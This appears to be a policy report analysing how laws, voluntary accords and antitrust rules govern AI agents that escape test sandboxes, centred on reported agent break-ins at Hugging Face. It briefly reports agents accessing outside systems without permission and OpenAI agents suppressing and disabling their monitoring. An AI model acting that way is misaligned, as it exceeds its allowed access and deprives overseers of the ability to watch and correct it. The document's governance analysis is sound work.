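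### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws turn parts of the frameworks into legal duties and give someone outside the company the power to punish a breach.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Every provider must document its models, explain them to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report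 serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires signatories always to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, and generally to involve outside evaluators.

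The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Of all the rules in these laws, the five-day deadline comes closest to a duty to report a break-in as such.

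It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. The AI Act governs models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The code asks signatories to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development, but a company could argue that an experimental model it never intends to sell is outside the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might apply that exception to an agent that escaped onto the internet, although lawmakers were thinking of planned trials. The Hugging Face breach would be a mixed case, because only one of the two models involved was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

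### SB 53 makes companies follow what they publish

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

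A company's promise therefore becomes legally enforceable once it is in the company's SB 53 framework. If a developer wrote there that it runs all its hacking tests without internet access, and then left a connection open, California could sue it for violating the framework. If the developer wrote only that it uses "appropriate isolation", a violation would be much harder to prove. This gives company lawyers a reason to leave precise statements about sandboxes out of the framework.

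OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate documents for legal compliance. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's policy leaves SB 53's requirements to separate compliance frameworks, partly because the law has its own definition of catastrophic risk. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but the best-known promises may not be the enforceable ones.

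Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode makes a sharper version of this criticism. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Calvin considers Anthropic the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that he objects that the weaker one contains nothing binding on internal deployment. SB 53 does require a framework to address risks from internal use. But a company can describe how it assesses those risks without promising any particular limit on an agent, so Calvin's complaint may be right even if Anthropic complies with the law.

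SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and excludes a break-in that hurts nobody. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

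An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions an episode that comes closer to this part of the definition than the Hugging Face breach does. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI would have to report this to the state depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe.

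### California's lawsuit uses older law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the claims reported in the press rest on general law. He alleges that OpenAI's poorly secured and monitored tests are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. Boone reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

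These claims fit the break-in better than SB 53's reporting rule does. A danger to the public can count as a nuisance before anyone is hurt, and California can ask a court for an order governing how OpenAI runs its tests. Federal computer-crime law would be awkward to apply because it generally punishes people who intend to gain access, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

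The penalties are hard to predict. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. The total would be only $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents Bonta alleges as one violation, but it could be enormous if the court counted every user a deceptive promise reached. A court order could matter more than the penalties because it might require specific infrastructure controls and a way to check them, which SB 53 does not.

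OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support its claim about other laboratories. They are a weak defence, but they strengthen the case for a rule that covers all developers, because a judgment or settlement would bind only OpenAI. A lawsuit also comes late, since California sued four months after the breach and the case was still at an early stage on 4 December.

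### New York and the federal proposals

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. That is shorter than California's usual 15 days, but the 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

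Congress could override these state laws and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would do this to a significant extent, according to thezvi, who covered the leaked text. He describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, and says it is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He does not think it is clearly better than passing no bill, given how much state law it would replace. Calvin says the bill appears to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

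In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes a law that would go further. Mathur reports that it would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. These rules would cover a test environment months before a review tied to a release date would. As of 4 December, the law was still one executive's proposal, and companies had no federal duty of this kind to prepare for.

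### Australia's advice on test environments

Governments have been more specific about sandboxes in non-binding guidance. In October, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued a guide on agent incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber defence, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November.

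The Australian guidance describes almost exactly the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers tests of hacking ability in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests that reduce or switch off model-level safeguards. It warns testers not to rely solely on instructions to the model or on safeguards built into it. Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are consistent with this advice because they combine such instructions with a sandbox.

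The directorate wants organisations to work out before a test how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should keep permissions narrow and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. They should also rehearse an emergency shutdown, so that operators know they can isolate a system or stop a run.

The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which is sensible because they can also refuse them. It does not cover agents in everyday use, which the directorate addresses in separate advice.

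### The accord beside the frameworks and the laws

In this table, the judge decides whether a company has met a requirement, and the checker gathers the evidence.

| Instrument | Trigger | Required control | Judge | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None; it covers each company's models | Keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways | The company, with a board committee | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | None known |
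| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Weapons, sabotage or automated research | Publish risks and safeguards; add logging and security projects at the research threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yearly outside review of procedures; outside review of some reports | None in the policy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability, including hacking | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | OpenAI's leadership | Safety Advisory Group and a board committee | None in the framework |
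| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability levels, including hacking | Safety case before release and before some large internal uses | Google's governance bodies | Mainly Google's own staff | None in the framework |
| EU AI Act and code | A model with systemic risk on the EU market | Reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission | AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
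| California's SB 53 | A large developer of frontier models | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents | Courts | Attorney general; no outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A large developer of frontier models | Publish safety protocols; report incidents in 72 hours | Courts | State oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
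| Australian guidance | A high-risk test of an agent's hacking ability | Contain the agent, limit its credentials, rehearse shutdown | The organisation's leaders | Nobody outside | None |

The accord makes the broadest promise about access, but breaking it carries the weakest consequence. The EU can impose the heaviest fine, but whether its rules apply depends on the model's place in the market. The test itself triggers only the Australian guidance.

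### A break-in under each set of rules

Suppose a large American developer tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its refusals switched off. A configuration error leaves the internet connection open. The model finds a password belonging to a small French software company, enters its server and copies a few hundred customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the developer discovers the breach ten days later.

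If the White House accord's promise about "its models" includes models under test, the accord required the developer to prevent this, and the developer has broken its promise. The auditor should report the open connection to the board committee, but the accord does not require the developer to tell the French company, the public or the government.

Anthropic's policy would not have required the company to prevent the hacking, because hacking crosses none of the policy's thresholds. If the latest Risk Report had described such tests as cut off from the internet, Anthropic would have to disclose the deviation, generally in the next report, which might be months away. OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards during the test only if the model had reached a Critical level. Under Google's framework, the safety case would normally come after the test but before release.

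If the EU's rules apply to the model and the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer that signed the code must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning about it. A developer that learned of the break-in ten days after it happened could therefore report on the fifteenth day and still be on time. If the exemption for research and testing applies, the developer does not have to report the break-in.

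By contrast, EU data protection law clearly requires the French company to report the theft of customers' personal data. It must normally tell the national regulator within 72 hours of learning of the theft, unless the theft is unlikely to put those customers at risk. So the victim may have to report the break-in when the developer doesn't. But the victim may not know about it, as happened in two of Anthropic's cases. The duty to notify that the Trump administration announced on 9 October is aimed at this problem.

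SB 53 probably requires no incident report, since nobody was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the agent had hidden its activity from the developer's monitors, the developer would have to consider whether this was deception that raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer could not easily rely on the exception for evaluations, because a test of hacking is not designed to bring out deception. California could also seek a penalty if the developer's published framework had promised an isolated test. The shorter deadline in New York's RAISE Act would apply only if the break-in met that law's definition of a safety incident.

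Suppose the server belonged to a hospital, and the agent shut down a system and injured a patient. The developer made the same mistake, but California's 15-day reporting rule would probably apply, and the deadline would fall to 24 hours if other patients were in imminent danger. In the EU, a serious disruption of the hospital could shorten the code's deadline to two days. The developer could not have known in advance which server the agent would find, so a duty to contain agents would have to apply to the open connection, wherever it leads.

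## Have voluntary commitments of this kind been kept?

Breaking the White House accord carries no known penalty, so its value depends on whether AI companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. Most of the same companies made similar promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. They have usually kept the ones that only required them to publish something. Their record on more demanding promises is either worse or hidden from outsiders.

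### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered watermarking, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address problems such as climate change. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, only xAI had not signed the earlier commitments.

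Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, giving 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

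The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. The forum's technical reports may have helped, but its six members were all among the first seven companies to sign, so the comparison cannot isolate what the forum contributed.

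The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which is the commitment closest to an infrastructure control. The paper gives two average scores for it, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because Palantir has full marks in the table but also appears in a list of companies with no points. Scoring it at zero produces the lower average. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

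These scores measure what companies disclosed. Except on public reporting, no company had promised to publish how it kept its commitments, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. A company that scored zero on security may therefore have weak security, or may just not have disclosed its measures. Some high scores are also hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce audio or images, and the others got the points by default. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway.

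None of the 30 questions covers how a company contains a model under test, so OpenAI and Anthropic could earn the two highest scores and, 18 months later, have the best-documented break-ins. The scoring rightly follows the wording of the commitments, but a good record on one set of promises is weak evidence that a company will keep a different set.

Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a progress report six months after making a commitment. For the 2026 accord, that would be the end of March 2027. The accord doesn't require one, but the companies could easily agree to write it.

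### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The commitments from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 are easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a document by a deadline. The document was a safety framework with the company's thresholds for intolerable risk, due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

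Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in the month of the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise probably deserves little credit for those three. By September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only one more, from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. By December 2025, ten months after the French summit, METR had found 12 frameworks, including new ones from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

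METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. If those two also count as failures, eight of the 20 signatories broke a promise that required only a document. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026. Mistral signed the Paris call five months later.

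Some published frameworks omit commitments made in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six companies appear in both lists (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), although every signatory had accepted both duties.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the demanding criteria only partly explain the low scores.

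Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in companies' frameworks but did not check whether the companies kept them. Their findings help explain why checking is difficult. Most companies write that they "may consider" an important step, such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate", which makes the commitments hard to break. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AI developers define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it, and revise their commitments on their own. The auditors in the White House accord could take over the judging, but each company will probably still write the standards.

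### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

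Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, no company scored above a D+.

The grades combine indicators of whether a company signed or followed voluntary commitments with measures of how its models perform on safety tests. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company that disagrees with the call may lose credit without having broken any promise.

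Companies also dispute some of the evidence. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for example, deny US allegations of ties to the Chinese military. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report or assess how much they invest in protecting model weights. A company with good but undisclosed practices could fairly object to its grade, although it could have described some of them in the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey.

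The reviewers considered evidence up to five weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared the highest grade for risk assessment, but the reviewers noted a relevant gap at OpenAI. The company disclosed that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use", so staff were already using a model before any outside assessment of it was complete.

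The index is better for tracking how promises change, because the institute reviews mostly the same companies every six months. In this edition, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when risks became too high. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. The index doesn't cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

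### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

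*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this had not happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred the new policy's flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

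A pledge to pause is meant to bind a company that later changes its mind, so it only matters when the company would rather continue. Anthropic had expected its competitors to follow its example, and they didn't. This explains the change to its pledge better than the existence of strong competitors, which it already had in 2023.

Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which is much better than leaving a pledge in place and ignoring it. Strictly speaking, it withdrew the pledge rather than breaking it, but the practical result is similar for anyone who had relied on it.

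One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse it. The reviewers are more worried that developers now make their caution depend on what competitors do. Companies with such policies can all loosen their safeguards together, each citing the others, without breaking a promise.

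The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's pledge in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. That pledge makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and so decides when the pledge applies, but that would make the pledge look very weak.

### Pauses that nobody had promised

Later in 2026, companies stopped or delayed some of their most valuable work even though no law required it. Besides the halts that followed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused frontier training in September, and Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January.

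Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also restricted access to its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute notes that the June suspension of Mythos's successor, Fable 5, followed the US export-control order, so it isn't evidence of voluntary restraint.

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped without waiting for the other, but only briefly. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, and even a two-month delay is much easier to bear than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old pledge could have required.

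The pauses are not examples of kept promises either, because OpenAI and Anthropic did more than they had offered. By the summer, both companies had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three made this conditional on several companies in different countries stopping together under terms that everyone could verify. OpenAI and Anthropic later went further, mostly after a failure had become public. Anthropic's delay until January may be an exception, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

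Companies that decide case by case can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing a policy, but outsiders can't rely on such decisions in advance. OpenAI let an evaluation continue after an alert in June and stopped its training after an escape in September. A person whose server was at risk could not have known which decision the company would make.

### Responsible Care and its missing sanctions

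The US chemical industry began regulating itself because its reputation had suffered, a concern that AI developers would recognise. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

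Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and reported it to the association each year. A decade later, the association had not expelled any member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions data that 3,606 US chemical facilities had to report by law between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business, to measure whether members of the programme improved faster than other firms.

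Members did not improve faster than non-members. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong, and in the main analysis members improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during those years, so this comparison relied on little data. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

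The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that may have had nothing to do with Responsible Care. The study has weaknesses. Its models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did.

King and Lenox blame opportunism. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like the careful companies. They also point out that the association was protecting a shared reputation, and could do so by changing public opinion without changing what factories released. AI developers face the same temptation, because an accord or a standards body can reassure people as soon as it is announced, long before anyone knows whether agents are better contained.

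Responsible Care later became stricter. The industry's response to the research, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), mentions a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and usually on impartial checks as well. He also cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care improve, though he has an obvious interest in that account.

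### What made the nuclear industry different?

US nuclear operators regulate themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful in reducing accident risk. The industry had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also act as an outside auditor and punish companies that ignored the institute. The institute twice chose to share its own assessment with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

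It is hard to tell how much the institute achieved by itself, because the commission was regulating the same plants. Still, the combination of the two is a better model than Responsible Care for controls on agents, where one careless company can harm people who never chose to deal with it.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None; members assessed themselves | Yes, with the regulator as an outside auditor | METR at Anthropic; short pilots at OpenAI; auditors for six companies due by 31 December |
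| Sanctions | Expulsion possible but unused | The regulator could order a shutdown | None known in the accord; fines under some separate laws |
| Regulator behind the scheme | None | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None for the accord or SAFA |
| Size | About 180 firms | Few companies | Six in the accord; three planning SAFA |
| Competition | Ordinary market competition | Limited by regulation | Intense |

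The AI efforts are most like the nuclear institute in size. With only six companies involved, each can watch the others closely, and a laggard is easier to notice. The companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. But they compete as hard as chemical companies did, and their joint rules lack the regulatory backing that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's rules have.

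The EU and California can punish a company under their own laws, but neither enforces the accord's promise about access. The accord's auditors could partly make up for this if they had the right to report a serious, uncorrected failure to a government body that could stop a test or a training run. The nuclear institute did much the same when it shared its assessments. Amodei's proposed federal law would let regulators block training.

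AI also lacks the kind of data that King and Lenox used. US factories above a certain size had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to the trade association, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Wang and colleagues had only what companies chose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute relied mostly on such disclosures too. If developers had to report publicly every time an agent entered an outside system without permission, researchers could find out in a few years whether the accord's signatories have fewer break-ins than other companies. Without that requirement, a fall in known incidents could mean that agents are better contained or that companies are disclosing less.

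## May rivals lawfully set controls together, and whom does it favour?

US law lets competing companies write safety standards together, but it limits what they may agree to do with them. A shared log format would almost certainly be lawful, while an agreement to train new models more slowly could be illegal even if every company that joined believed it would protect people. Smaller developers also object that the market leaders might write controls that suit their own businesses.

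### The rule against restraints of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the law as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They presume that certain agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are unreasonable, and condemn them without a detailed inquiry. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then point to its benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

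Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company does not violate it by deciding alone to slow its training or to keep poorly contained agents off its service. Companies have good reason to be careful about joint decisions, because private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to joint standards, which often help customers by making products safer or easier to combine. But safety does not excuse every restraint. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

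### How steel makers won a vote on plastic pipe

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) shows how members can capture a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code approved steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Indian Head made plastic conduit and asked the association to approve it too.

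One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, but the members still had to vote on it at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, planned with others in the steel business to defeat it, and together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube's recruits included its own employees, sales agents and the wife of one of its sales directors. At the meeting, organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the recruits. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

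The steel group had not broken any of the association's rules, but a jury found that it had subverted the process and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before the usual tripling. Allied Tube argued that it was trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, which US law generally protects as lobbying. The Supreme Court ruled that this protection did not cover the harm that the standard itself did in the market, because Allied Tube had a financial interest and had helped make the decision inside a private association of market participants.

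The steel makers could lawfully have argued that plastic conduit gives off toxic fumes in a fire. The Court did not object to industry experts debating the merits, and it recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition when they are based on objective judgement and set through a procedure that keeps interested members from biasing the result. SAFA, the planned standards body, would need such a procedure from the start, because its founders compete with many of the companies its standards might affect.

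### Protection for the organisation, but not its members

Congress gave standards organisations limited protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If an organisation tells the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about the work in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the organisation, instead of three times as much.

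To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary standards by consensus, with open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures and a right of appeal. A body in which three companies wrote the rules and held all the votes would probably not qualify. The Act also does not protect the companies that take part. If SAFA's members used a standard to shut out a rival, the rival could still sue them for triple damages.

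### A log format, a certified sandbox and a joint slowdown

If several frontier developers agreed to record their agents' actions in the same format, with standard fields for each tool call, approval and blocked connection, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. Each company could still train any model and sell it to anyone. Investigators could compare records from different companies, and a victim of a break-in could search them more easily.

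The contents of the logs need more care than the format, because full logs could reveal a rival's customers, sales volumes or unreleased products. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 statement covers information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. Developers could therefore remove the customer's name and exchange the address an agent attacked and the method it used.

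If rival companies agree not to connect their models and services to any agent that lacks a certified sandbox, they could prevent real harm, but they could also put a small agent maker out of business. Lawyers call such an agreement a group boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies would not supply gas for burners that lacked a trade association's seal of approval, and that the association's tests were not objective and its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

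Courts are more suspicious of a boycott when the group controls something competitors need, and access to the leading models may well qualify. The companies would have a poor defence if the certificate required a member's own product, and a much better one if any sandbox could earn it by blocking a published set of escape attempts. They would be safer still if the certifying body published the results and let each company decide for itself which agents to admit.

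In a joint slowdown, companies might agree not to start training larger models before a certain date. This directly restricts competition between them, since customers choose AI products partly by capability. A court could treat it like an agreement to limit output, which courts often condemn without a detailed inquiry. The companies' obvious defence, that racing each other is dangerous, closely resembles the one the US Supreme Court rejected in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978).

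A 1969 case is a partial precedent for agreements to restrain technical progress. The Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers who agreed to slow their work would be trying to protect the public, while the car makers' alleged agreement delayed a technology that did so. That difference matters morally but may not matter much to a court, because antitrust law mainly protects competition. No court has yet ruled on an agreement to slow AI, so the developers might persuade a judge to apply the full rule of reason.

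A joint ban on live internet access during training would carry a legal risk somewhere between that of the log format and that of the slowdown. It would probably make training slower and more expensive, but as a side effect of containing the model. The companies would have a stronger legal case if they limited the rule to a well-documented danger, such as the open connections behind several break-ins in 2026, and let a developer use any method that contains a model equally well.

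### Does anyone need an exemption?

Amodei wrote in his essay of 12 September that the US government should mediate talks between developers or "at least enable" them. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, said that the company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

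Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because they may have been discussing different things. Amodei wanted companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. OpenAI's Lehane was defending talks that, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, appeared to concern cooperation on safety, with no broader agreement to slow development. Existing law leaves far more room for talks about safety than for talks about slowing development.

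Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law can accommodate coordination on safety, and said that laboratories that brought him specific concerns "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", business slang for building an advantage that keeps competitors out.

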